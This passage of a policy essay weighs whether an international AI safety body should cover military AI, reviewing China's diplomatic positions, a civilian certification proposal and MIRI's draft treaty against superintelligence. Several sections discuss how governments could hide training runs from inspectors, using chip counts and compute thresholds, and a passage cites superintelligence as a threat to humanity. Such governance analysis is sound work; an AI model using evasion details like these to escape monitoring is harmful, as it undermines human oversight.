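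China made its most practical proposal in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper submitted to the UN that April. It suggested a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" for military AI, with stricter management for riskier systems. This is close to the standard-setting function of a safety body. But in the same passage China asks countries to build their own legal and regulatory systems according to national conditions, and it does not specify who would run the tests or see the results.

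China's State Council Information Office restated the government's position in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The paper promises that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence commits the country to advancing its "military intelligence" (equipping its forces with AI) in line with global military trends and its own security needs. These commitments are compatible only if keeping pace with rivals does not count as racing, and most governments in an arms race would describe themselves as keeping pace.

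The white paper also shows that Beijing has become more cautious about binding rules on AI. It describes a legally binding instrument as the "fundamental solution" to an arms race in outer space. For military AI, it proposes a "universally inclusive international mechanism" and a framework based on broad consensus, but does not repeat the proposal for a treaty against unacceptable weapons.

Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, took the same position at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva on 15 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchanges as the first such gathering under UN auspices. According to Fudan University's summary of the speech, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen called military AI an irreversible trend, said that weapons should remain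 under human control at all times, and wanted the UN to play "an appropriate role". The Straits Times adds that he warned of miscalculation and escalation. He thus accepted that military AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but the summary does not mention him proposing any body to prevent one.

### Why China stayed out of the Political Declaration

China does not appear to have given an official reason for staying out of the Political Declaration. The closest thing to one is in the white paper, where China rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by "certain country blocs" and argues that such rules cannot replace universally accepted norms or justify sanctions. The passage covers space and cyberspace as well as AI, and it does not name the Declaration. Still, the Declaration is an obvious example of what China criticises there, because the United States drafted it outside the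 UN and then circulated it for endorsement.

Chinese officials have said equally little about the REAIM summits. After China declined to back the Seoul summit's document in 2024, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson listed China's principles and said that other parties had recognised them. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports no explanation for the refusal.

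When the State Department announced the Declaration's new endorsers in November 2023, analysts told Wang (*US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*) that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. In 2024, an analyst quoted by Fox News argued that Beijing distrusts any agreement it has not helped to design.

Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the February 2026 REAIM summit. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a subsequent article by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily. Jin thought the term "responsible use" too vague and complained that the text did nothing to offset the advantages of states that had moved first. He also wrote that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its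 own systems. His article may reflect official thinking, but it is not a government statement, and it concerns the REAIM declaration, not the American one.

China's objection to the Political Declaration's origin explains its refusal to sign better than a wish to preserve military options does. The Declaration is not binding, and much of it repeats what China recommends in its own papers, including operator training and the ability to shut systems down, so signing would have restricted the army little. The objection to the Declaration's origin explains why Beijing would refuse a text whose content it mostly accepts, and it also fits the complaint about "country blocs". Both explanations could be true, since a government that wants to preserve its military options may welcome a procedural reason not to sign.

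If China objects mainly to where an agreement originates, a safety body negotiated at the UN with China's participation would avoid that objection. A body that Washington designed with its allies and then opened to others would face it again, even if it covered only civilian AI.

### What the army's programmes suggest

China's promises are hard to compare with its conduct because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes little about its systems. The available evidence is mostly about ambitions, and some of it is old, but it helps show what the diplomats' wording would allow.

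Kania reported in 2018 that the PLA was pursuing drone swarms, electronic warfare and AI support for commanders' decisions. She also found that the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an AI weapon as any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The loitering drone would meet this definition whether or not it had a recall button. The PLA's definition therefore included weapons that the diplomats' five features leave out, although military thinking may have changed since.

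None of this breaks a Chinese promise, because China promised very little. It never promised not to develop swarms, and the 2022 paper allows swarms that an operator can stop. The PLA's plans put the most strain on China's commitment to human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Faster decisions would leave commanders less time to question the AI's output.

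There is some reason to think the PLA takes control seriously. Kania points out that it prizes centralised command and hesitates to give even its human officers much latitude, so it is unlikely to trust machines readily. The Communist Party also worries about unpredictable software. Kania recalls a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Party. But she also judged that the PLA had little objection to a human supervising a system without directly controlling it. Chinese officials may mean this kind of supervision when they say "under human control".

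In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University urged Beijing and Washington to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy, The Straits Times reported. Treasury Secretary Bessent described an understanding between Trump and Xi, but it does not settle the definition because, according to VOA, it did not appear in any written statement after their talks.

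Human control also gives China a way to criticise Washington. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin insisted on human primacy in military AI when asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' technology (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). China may sincerely support this principle, but criticism of a rival is weak evidence of how the PLA runs its own systems.

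Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also cites Lora Saalman, a SIPRI researcher, who sees signs that both China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, despite their 2024 agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

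Chinese companies matter as much to a safety body as the Chinese military does. China's policy of "civil-military fusion" encourages the two to share technology, and Kania warned that it blurs the boundary between civilian and military AI. A body limited to civilian AI would have to decide which Chinese systems count as civilian while the government is trying to bring the two sectors closer together.

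### Arms control, in other forums

Beijing treats military AI mainly as an arms control issue and wants to discuss it in forums that already deal with arms. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons. For military AI more broadly, China looks to the UN, as Shen did in Geneva. It wants the wider framework to work by consensus, as the CCW does, so Beijing could block any rule it disliked under either.

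Chinese officials tend to leave armed forces out when they speak about AI safety. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, spoke at a conference in Xi'an in August 2026 (Sun 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). He warned that some models reportedly could attack critical infrastructure, called for AI to remain under human control, and praised China's new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. He did not mention armed forces, although they are among the most likely users of a model that can attack infrastructure.

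The separation is much less clear inside the ministry. Its Department of Arms Control handles AI along with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The department's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, puts plans for helping developing countries with AI next to the 2025 submission on military AI. The ministry lists Sun as the department's director general and Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation to the 2026 REAIM summit, as one of his deputies. Washington has no equivalent department. It divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, according to The Straits Times.

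Chinese diplomats also present the two subjects together when it suits them. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025), a speech to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the ambassador invited countries to join the Shanghai organisation and then discussed the risks of military AI, but he did not propose that the organisation deal with those risks. China therefore separates the subjects by forum, and it could change this without reorganising its bureaucracy because the same officials already know both subjects.

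Those officials would bring their arms-control approach to a safety body, including a restrictive view of transparency. The 2025 white paper says that nuclear-armed states should decide voluntarily what to disclose, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice. It calls for stricter international verification of chemical weapons, but in a passage about weapons that Japan abandoned in China. If the department took the same view of military AI as it does of nuclear weapons, it would give an international body policy papers and speeches but would not let inspectors examine the models.

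## The case for leaving military uses out

Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any willingness to let foreigners inspect its military AI, so some supporters of an international body conclude that it should cover only civilian AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most developed proposal of this kind. Writers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly discussed narrow talks between the United States and China, so they support excluding armed forces from a body's mandate only indirectly.

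### The certification proposal

Trager and his co-authors propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards for frontier AI and certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn its certificate by writing the standards into law and showing it could enforce them. Its own regulator would oversee developers, and the organisation would audit the regulator. The standards might require countries to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

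Certified countries would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. In the stronger version, a country must write these restrictions into its own law before it receives a certificate. Governments normally have to act together to punish a violator, but under this version the restrictions would apply unless governments acted together to prevent it.

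One report treats AI as civilian unless its builders work under the "direct authority of the state" on something sensitive, such as defence or intelligence. This leaves out government laboratories doing such work, a narrower exclusion than the UN's. A company that sold its model to an army would still need a licence to train it, because the state did not build it. But the report also says the distinction rests on "the application context of the technology". By that test the model becomes military once the army uses it, and everything armed forces use is left out.

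The authors still see military AI as risky. They write that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that states competing militarily may take greater risks than companies competing for customers. They want governments to work on military rules in parallel. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack leave out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes because they expect these to need "a distinct regulatory approach".

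### Great powers will not admit inspectors

A body meant to prevent catastrophes needs the United States and China as members, and neither would join one that could inspect its armed forces. The mandate should therefore leave armed forces out.

People who have negotiated with China tend to believe the second premise. The former American diplomat Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing is hesitant to offer the transparency and restraint that arms control depends on. It appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise the two governments to exchange technical practices rather than aim for arms control.

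Some Chinese scholars also want a limited agenda, though one that includes some military subjects. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and prefers "narrow, issue-specific areas", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But she does not ask for a military exclusion, and her *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* lists autonomous military systems among the fields in which instability can spread from one country to others. The newsletter also quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who both include nuclear command in their proposals.

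One objection is that a government can refuse inspectors and still accept other checks. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance independently, so neither would have to rely on an international inspectorate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which China threatens war over an American breakthrough and the United States accepts monitoring of its AI development to avoid the war. Kimmel also polled people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues, and nuclear risk was one of only two topics out of twelve that they gave a better than even chance of productive talks.

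Supporters of exclusion can reasonably answer that Kimmel asked about talks, which require far less of a government than inspection does. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that even the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons was not a formal agreement, and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The monitoring scenario works only because one side threatens war, and an institution should not need such a threat to get started.

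The second premise is still an empirical claim. If either government let outsiders check a military AI programme, supporters of leaving military uses out would have to concede that the exclusion isn't needed to get governments to join.

The argument also rests on an unstated premise, that excluding military uses would be enough to bring the great powers in, and the evidence so far is discouraging. In August 2023 Trager and colleagues thought that regulating some aspects of civilian AI internationally "appears feasible today", and they recommended that governments agree on the proposed organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments held a summit that November, but three years after the proposal no such organisation exists, so leaving armies out may be necessary but has not been sufficient. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep any global forum on AI risk "rigidly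 non-regulatory", which would rule out certifying civilian AI as well.

### Secrecy would block reporting

A safety body would need truthful reports about training runs, test results and accidents. Armed forces keep such information secret, especially from rivals, who would also be members. A mandate that covered armed forces would therefore produce few useful reports, and it might make governments more guarded about their civilian models.

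Even the rules on military AI are often secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence out of its survey because governments frequently regulate it through unpublished instruments, and an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. A body with legal powers could demand more than researchers can, but it would start out knowing just as little.

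Governments also worry about spying. Trager and colleagues expect that states with weaker AI industries may try to use an international body to learn technological secrets. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly a senior export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing, as valuing talks for the "visibility into where China is going" that they provide. She added that without talks the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, or to exploit them. Her remarks would give a Chinese general good grounds for keeping his models out of any such exchange.

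But companies also have secrets to protect, such as their algorithms. To protect them, Trager and colleagues would leave inspection to each country's own regulator, which would act as a "firewall" between developers and the international body. A defence ministry could similarly have its own inspectorate, which the international body would audit. Incident reports would reveal even less. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, includes subgroups for both military and non-military AI. Washington has itself proposed a way to notify China of certain AI-related national security incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

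A supporter of exclusion can answer that the firewall works only if the body can judge the regulator behind it, which would be very hard if the inspectorate's rules, staff and findings were classified. A government also might not use an incident line when it matters. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

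Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit between Trump and Xi produced no formal AI agreement. The planned US–China incident line may still test the argument for leaving military uses out. If both armed forces report real failures over it, supporters of that argument would have to concede that secrecy is a reason to keep armies out of inspection and licensing, but not out of incident alerts.

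### Other forums already handle weapons

Governments already discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW, and military AI more broadly at the REAIM summits and the UN. Supporters of an exclusion argue that if a safety body took up the same subjects, it would duplicate those talks and inherit their disputes. Trager and colleagues accept that "very different agreements" may end up governing military AI.

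Cai warns against using AI security to justify treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. She was writing about US–China cooperation, not a body's mandate, but her concern is a further reason for separation, because a body that supervised armies and companies together could well encourage such treatment.

Separate channels have produced at least one result. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua with helping to prepare the governments' May 2024 meeting on military AI in Geneva. The leaders' statement on nuclear weapons followed that November. Two participants in the unofficial talks published new proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. The Straits Times reported that Melanie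 Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, and that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan wants a military hotline for AI incidents.

But these forums deal with only part of military AI. Arguello, who writes on military AI and arms control, notes that the CCW talks address a narrower set of issues, while general AI agreements do not fully address the problems of military procurement, operations and security. The CCW's expert group has a mandate to draft elements of an instrument by consensus. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* describes growing support for banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restricting the others. Even if states agreed on this, the rules would not cover a defence laboratory's frontier model unless it was part of a weapon.

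The forums also have weak support. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest REAIM summit signed its agreement, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. CFR's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* adds that the American and Chinese delegations were substantially smaller than in 2024.

Supporters of the exclusion can reply that existing forums are weak because governments are reluctant, and that a new body would have the same governments as members. This is a good reply about drones but not about frontier models, which no existing forum examines. Supporters must therefore either limit the exclusion to weapons or accept that nobody would supervise frontier models used by militaries.

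### Companies build most frontier models

The first reason Trager and colleagues give is that companies, not armies, build the most advanced models. They argue that serious risks will therefore probably appear first in civilian AI, and that regulators should start there. They report that industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models in 2022. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI that year, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Nuclear weapons and the internet, by contrast, began in state programmes.

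The strength of the argument depends on which of the paper's two tests defines civilian AI. If the test is who built the model, the body would supervise a commercial model throughout its training, even if an air force were its main customer. If the test is how the model is used, knowing who builds models is much less reassuring, because a company could train a model for the military outside the rules.

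Even under the first test, the builder may not be the last to change the model. Trager and colleagues themselves say that systems built on top of large models can transform the models' capabilities and so need regulation. If a defence laboratory stripped out a commercial model's safeguards, or trained it further on classified data, it would be working under the state's direct authority and outside the mandate. A government could also take over a company's next training run, which both might prefer if licensing were slow.

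The proposal offers a partial remedy, suggesting that the organisation could track who owns AI chips and where they are, and that this information might later help with rules for non-civilian AI. If a government moved tens of thousands of chips into a secret programme, rivals might notice the gap in the records. They would be much less likely to notice a laboratory modifying a finished model, because that takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

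The premise that the private sector leads is the easiest to check, by counting who trains the largest models and who pays for them. The paper's figures are four years old, and it says that the private sector leads "at least for now". If governments took over frontier development, supporters could no longer claim that a civilian body would cover most of the danger. They would have to argue that it was the only body governments would accept.

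### A narrow body can be widened later

One argument for leaving military uses out is that they could be added later. A civilian body would develop monitoring methods and give its members experience of working together. Members could then extend its mandate to armed forces, so creating a narrow body now would be better than waiting for a broad one. Trager and colleagues call civilian regulation "an important first step" towards regulating military AI. They expect some benefit even before any extension, because armed forces rely on civilian technology and people may come to judge military systems by civilian standards. Harack's (2024) slides on the proposal, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, list laying the groundwork for military rules among its advantages.

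Supporters of modest US–China talks reason similarly. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks might eventually cover red lines, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Kimmel would begin with easy exchanges of information and build up to closer cooperation.

Waiting has a drawback, though. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that time to govern military AI is running out, because armed forces are integrating it and their institutions are becoming entrenched, which makes the integration hard to reverse. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be one such institution.

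The idea of extending the mandate later also conflicts with the first argument. If the great powers joined only because the mandate left out their forces, they would have strong reason to block an extension, and membership would make it easier for them to do so. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the countries with the most advanced AI industries a greater say in the organisation, perhaps through reserved seats on its board. Those countries probably also have the most military AI to protect. Experience at the UN is also discouraging, because diplomats widened the military exclusion in successive drafts in 2025.

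A supporter might answer that governments' interests change. A serious accident could make them want military rules, and a body that had kept companies' secrets for years would be easier to trust with some military secrets. The trade restrictions would also make it costly to leave in protest. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is evidence that members can come to follow existing rules more closely, but it does not show that they will accept rules on a subject they had insisted on leaving out.

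The histories of older bodies that began by excluding military uses could show how often such mandates widen. If they rarely do, supporters would have to defend a civilian-only body as a permanent arrangement. They would still have an argument, because such a body might stop a company from releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But they could no longer ask people who worry mainly about military AI to accept the exclusion as a first step.

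## The case for including military uses

Excluding armed forces from the mandate would disappoint many people who worry about military AI, but not all of them want an international AI safety body to supervise armies. Some want a treaty on weapons, and others would rather keep commercial models out of war. The fullest proposal to put armed forces under the same limits as companies comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods.

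### Who asks for what

Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty banning "killer robots" and for new international law to keep the use of force under human control. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes defining AI-powered autonomous weapons by how they behave, because existing frameworks do not distinguish them from conventional autonomous weapons. It also recommends involving AI researchers at every stage of regulation. The campaign's and the paper's proposals would not prevent a government from secretly training a frontier model in a defence laboratory.

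The Dutch Foreign Ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit in The Hague. Its members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) covers more than weapons, offering guidance to states, armed forces and industry on the whole life of a military AI system. According to the version published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, the states that signed the 2026 REAIM summit's text "take note" of the report, including its call for robust oversight, but diplomats use that phrase when they do not want to commit themselves.

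*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) was an early criticism of how safety policy treats military risk. It argues that policymakers focus on whether commercial models could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and neglect surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI and civilians' lives are at stake. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Almost no model had reached that threshold, so the rule in effect exempted the models armies were using.

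Khlaaf and her co-authors want developers to remove personal data from training sets, because that data can help an army find and track people. They also think it may be necessary to "insulate" military systems from commercial models. They do not ask for an international body, and their remedy could even support the case for a civilian-only mandate, since its limits would be much easier to define if armies stopped using commercial models.

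### How MIRI's draft binds armed forces

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has no military exclusion. Each state promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop everyone in its jurisdiction from developing it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The promise doesn't mention armies, but it covers them because they are part of the state.

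The draft turns this promise into limits on computing. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The developer's government would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could use no more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the agreement's technical body.

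A defence ministry would therefore face the same limits as a chatbot company. But the limits apply to training, chips and some research, not to weapons. An army could keep using existing models, and it could train drone software in runs small enough to need no approval. The targeting systems that worry Khlaaf and colleagues could stay in service.

MIRI's drafters expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring of their data centres, so they would let the technical body use more automated checks at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less access. One possible check works because training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If an army linked its chips with slow cables, inspectors could be fairly confident that it was not training a large model, without seeing what it used the chips for. The drafters admit that other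 members might find this special treatment unfair. Even at sensitive sites, operators would have to switch off any chips that the technical body could not verify.

The draft also gives armed forces a role in enforcement. If sanctions and other pressure fail, or in an emergency, it allows a state to sabotage or attack a facility that is working towards superintelligence, even in a country that never joined.

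The drafters concede that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that the United States and China start with smaller steps, the first being a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. MIRI would thus start by limiting what governments themselves may do, while Trager and colleagues would start with companies and hope to reach armies later.

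### Developers could relabel their work as defence

If armed forces are exempt, a developer that dislikes the rules has a reason to become a defence contractor, and a government that wants to win the AI race has a reason to help. MIRI's drafters do not discuss this possibility, but they raise a similar concern, that a treaty prohibiting only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent other kinds of AI so that they could keep racing. A defence exemption would be easier to exploit because developers would not have to invent a new kind of AI.

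Relabelling a civilian project as military would not exempt it from the limits in the MIRI draft, because they depend on the number of operations and chips, regardless of who owns the chips. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is meant to create superintelligence, so a ministry could not defend such a run by claiming a harmless purpose.

The best objection is that a narrower exemption could close most of this loophole without covering armies. If it applied only to what the state itself builds, as in one version of Trager and colleagues' proposal, a defence contractor would still need a licence. A developer could avoid the requirement only by becoming part of the government, which would cost most companies more than complying.

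Supporters of inclusion can reply that a government could pay those costs, and would be most willing to when it felt it was losing a race. Even the narrow exemption would leave government laboratories free to modify finished models. The relabelling argument is therefore strong against the broad exclusions in UN texts, which cover military purposes or a "military domain", and weaker against an exclusion limited to what the state builds itself. Judging how easily developers could switch from civilian to military work would require evidence about particular models and contracts.

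### Military rivalry drives the race

MIRI describes the AI race as a coordination problem in which nobody benefits from a superintelligence that its makers cannot control, but no state wants to fall behind its rivals in the meantime. The United States and China already treat AI as part of the military balance. The United States is rushing frontier models to its armed forces. China is trying to catch up, although its delegation at the 2026 REAIM summit urged countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", according to Geopolitechs. If governments refuse to slow their companies because they fear each other's armies, rules that cover only companies will not remove that fear.

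One objection is that commercial competition would drive the AI race even without military rivalry, since American companies invest far more in AI than their government does. Supporters of including military uses reply that military rivalry could still keep governments from ending the race, even if it did not start it. Governments often let regulators delay profitable products, but they are much less willing to accept a delay that they believe will help a rival's army.

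A harder objection is that a treaty would not remove the rivalry. A general who feared falling behind before the treaty would still fear it afterwards, and would have a reason to cheat. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. But members of a cartel would have the same reason to cheat, and they would have to agree on which applications were military.

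The rivalry argument shows that a civilian-only body would face constant pressure to relax its rules. Including armies might not relieve that pressure unless each side could check what the other's army was doing.

### Neither power would trust an exempt rival

The United States would be reluctant to limit its companies if it thought the Chinese army was training larger models, and China would reason the same way. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An exempt military programme would not have to run for long to cancel the effect of limits on companies. The drafters expect that even with no exemption, if governments merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, the "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips", and the United States would suspect China of the same.

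The objection is that an agreement can bind a military without letting other states see what it is doing. The drafters acknowledge that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside military facilities, so they rely partly on whistleblowers. Short-notice inspections would need the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own bases. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, also acknowledges in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

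Judging by the draft's figures, an army could probably hide a small training run more easily than a large one. A hundred H100s could exceed the limit of 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model in about 12 days, and the 10²⁴ limit on new models in about four months. The drafters do not expect satellites or power monitoring to find a cluster that small. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips about 32 years. To finish one in four months, an army would need about 10,000 chips, and the drafters think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of that size. Even a classified programme has probably bought its chips from suppliers whose sales records inspectors could check.

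Covering military AI would also change how governments interpret evidence of each other's AI development. If armies are exempt, a rival that sees a huge military data centre in a satellite photograph cannot tell whether anyone has broken the rules. If armies are covered, an undeclared centre is a violation, and the rival can protest, demand an explanation or leave the agreement. The trust argument is therefore much stronger for large training runs, which outsiders have some chance of detecting, than for modifications to finished models, which an army could hide just as easily if the rules covered them.

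The argument also applies more to limits than to standards. Washington could require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities without caring much what the Chinese army did, because testing does little to reduce the American lead. If it capped how powerful the models could be, it would care a great deal whether the Chinese army was bound by the same cap.

### States that expect to be targets

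Many governments are more likely to face military AI than to build it. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, from the European think tank ECDPM, calls the spread of military AI a test of multilateralism's credibility. It cites the use of AI in Ukraine and Gaza, and the US-Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026, which reportedly relied on real-time location analysis. A government that fears such a strike may see little point in a body that oversees civilian AI such as chatbots but not AI used for targeting.

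Human-rights campaigners make a legal argument for a similar conclusion. Writers from ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International argue in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Opinio Juris, 2026) that states have already accepted transparency, accountability and oversight for AI in general. Their examples include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the Global Digital Compact, the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act. But the last three exclude military or defence uses, so they are equally good evidence that governments accepted the principles on condition that armies were exempt.

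Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), prepared for the UN meeting in Geneva that June, has a firmer basis. It says that international human rights law already binds states throughout the life of an AI system, in peace and in war. Human rights law would therefore cover a defence laboratory in peacetime, when humanitarian law applies only in limited ways, but it would not provide inspectors.

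Supporters of a civilian-only body can answer that states worried about military AI have other forums. Just Security says the Geneva exchanges could lead to a single, universal UN process on the subject. Governments outside the great powers were also heard in five regional consultations in 2025, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's 2026 report for the UN's disarmament research institute. Military exclusions have not kept states away so far, since the General Assembly adopted the American-led resolution of 2024 without a vote. CFR says that governments unsure of their relations with Washington and Beijing find it hard to sign principles that either might oppose, so even the states most at risk might not insist on including military AI.

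Supporters of including military uses can reply that countries gave up nothing by backing the UN texts. Countries without an AI industry might well ask what they would get in return if a body with real powers asked them to track chips and refuse trade with states outside the system.

However, covering armed forces would not settle their complaint. MIRI's draft binds armed forces more firmly than any of the other proposals, but it gives the United States and China a veto over every important decision and authorises either of them to attack data centres in other countries as a last resort. A government that feared an American or Chinese strike would have good reason to dislike this agreement, even though it contains no military exclusion. Such governments probably care as much about who controls the body as about what it covers.

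### Useless, or incomplete?

Whether a military exclusion merely leaves a gap in the body's mandate or makes the mandate useless depends mostly on what the body is supposed to do.

MIRI's drafters want to prevent the creation of a superintelligence, which they say "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states even though a few more countries acquired the bomb. If the rules exempted an army that could build a superintelligence, limits on everyone else would only affect who built it first. A body with MIRI's purpose therefore has to cover military AI, provided armed forces have or could get the means to build a superintelligence.

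The body would still be useful for most other purposes if it exempted military AI. For example, it could test commercial models before release to stop criminals from using them to make a biological weapon. This would still prevent some attacks, because criminals are much more likely to get hold of a public model than a classified one. An alert about a stolen commercial model would be just as useful with the exemption as without it.

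The case for including military uses is less clear for licensing. A licence that only required good security and testing would be worth having even if armies were exempt. A licence that capped the size of training runs would take away part of each great power's advantage, and the cap would probably last only until one power suspected that another's army had exceeded it.

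## Middle options: covering dangerous systems whoever runs them

A clause can cover some military AI and exempt the rest, depending on who runs a system, what a government declares it to be for, how powerful it is, or what someone does with it. Each criterion draws the boundary in a different place, and developers could cross some of these boundaries much more easily than others.

### Four ways to write the clause

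The simplest version exempts military users. It might read: "This agreement does not apply to AI systems that a party's armed forces or defence ministry develops or operates." The body could require reports, test results or licence applications from companies, as far as its powers allowed, but nothing from a ministry. A company that trained a model for an air force would still be covered as the developer, but the air force's copy would be exempt from the day of delivery. One of the definitions of civilian AI offered by Trager and his co-authors is close to this, excluding only sensitive work under the state's direct authority.

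A small change to the clause, to "develops, operates or commissions", would exempt the company's defence work as well. American nuclear weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so the sample wording would cover them, which its drafters might not have intended.

Another version exempts declared military uses: "This agreement does not apply to an AI system that a party has declared to the body as developed and used exclusively for military purposes." The body could require the declaration, which might contain only a reference number, a date and the name of the responsible ministry. It could not ask what the system did, but it could reconsider the exemption if the same model appeared in a civilian product. The exclusions in the EU's AI Act and the Chinese-led UN resolution of 2024 are also based on military purpose, but neither requires governments to declare what they are exempting.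 Nuclear safeguards agreements have a comparable procedure for fuel that a state wants to use in submarines.

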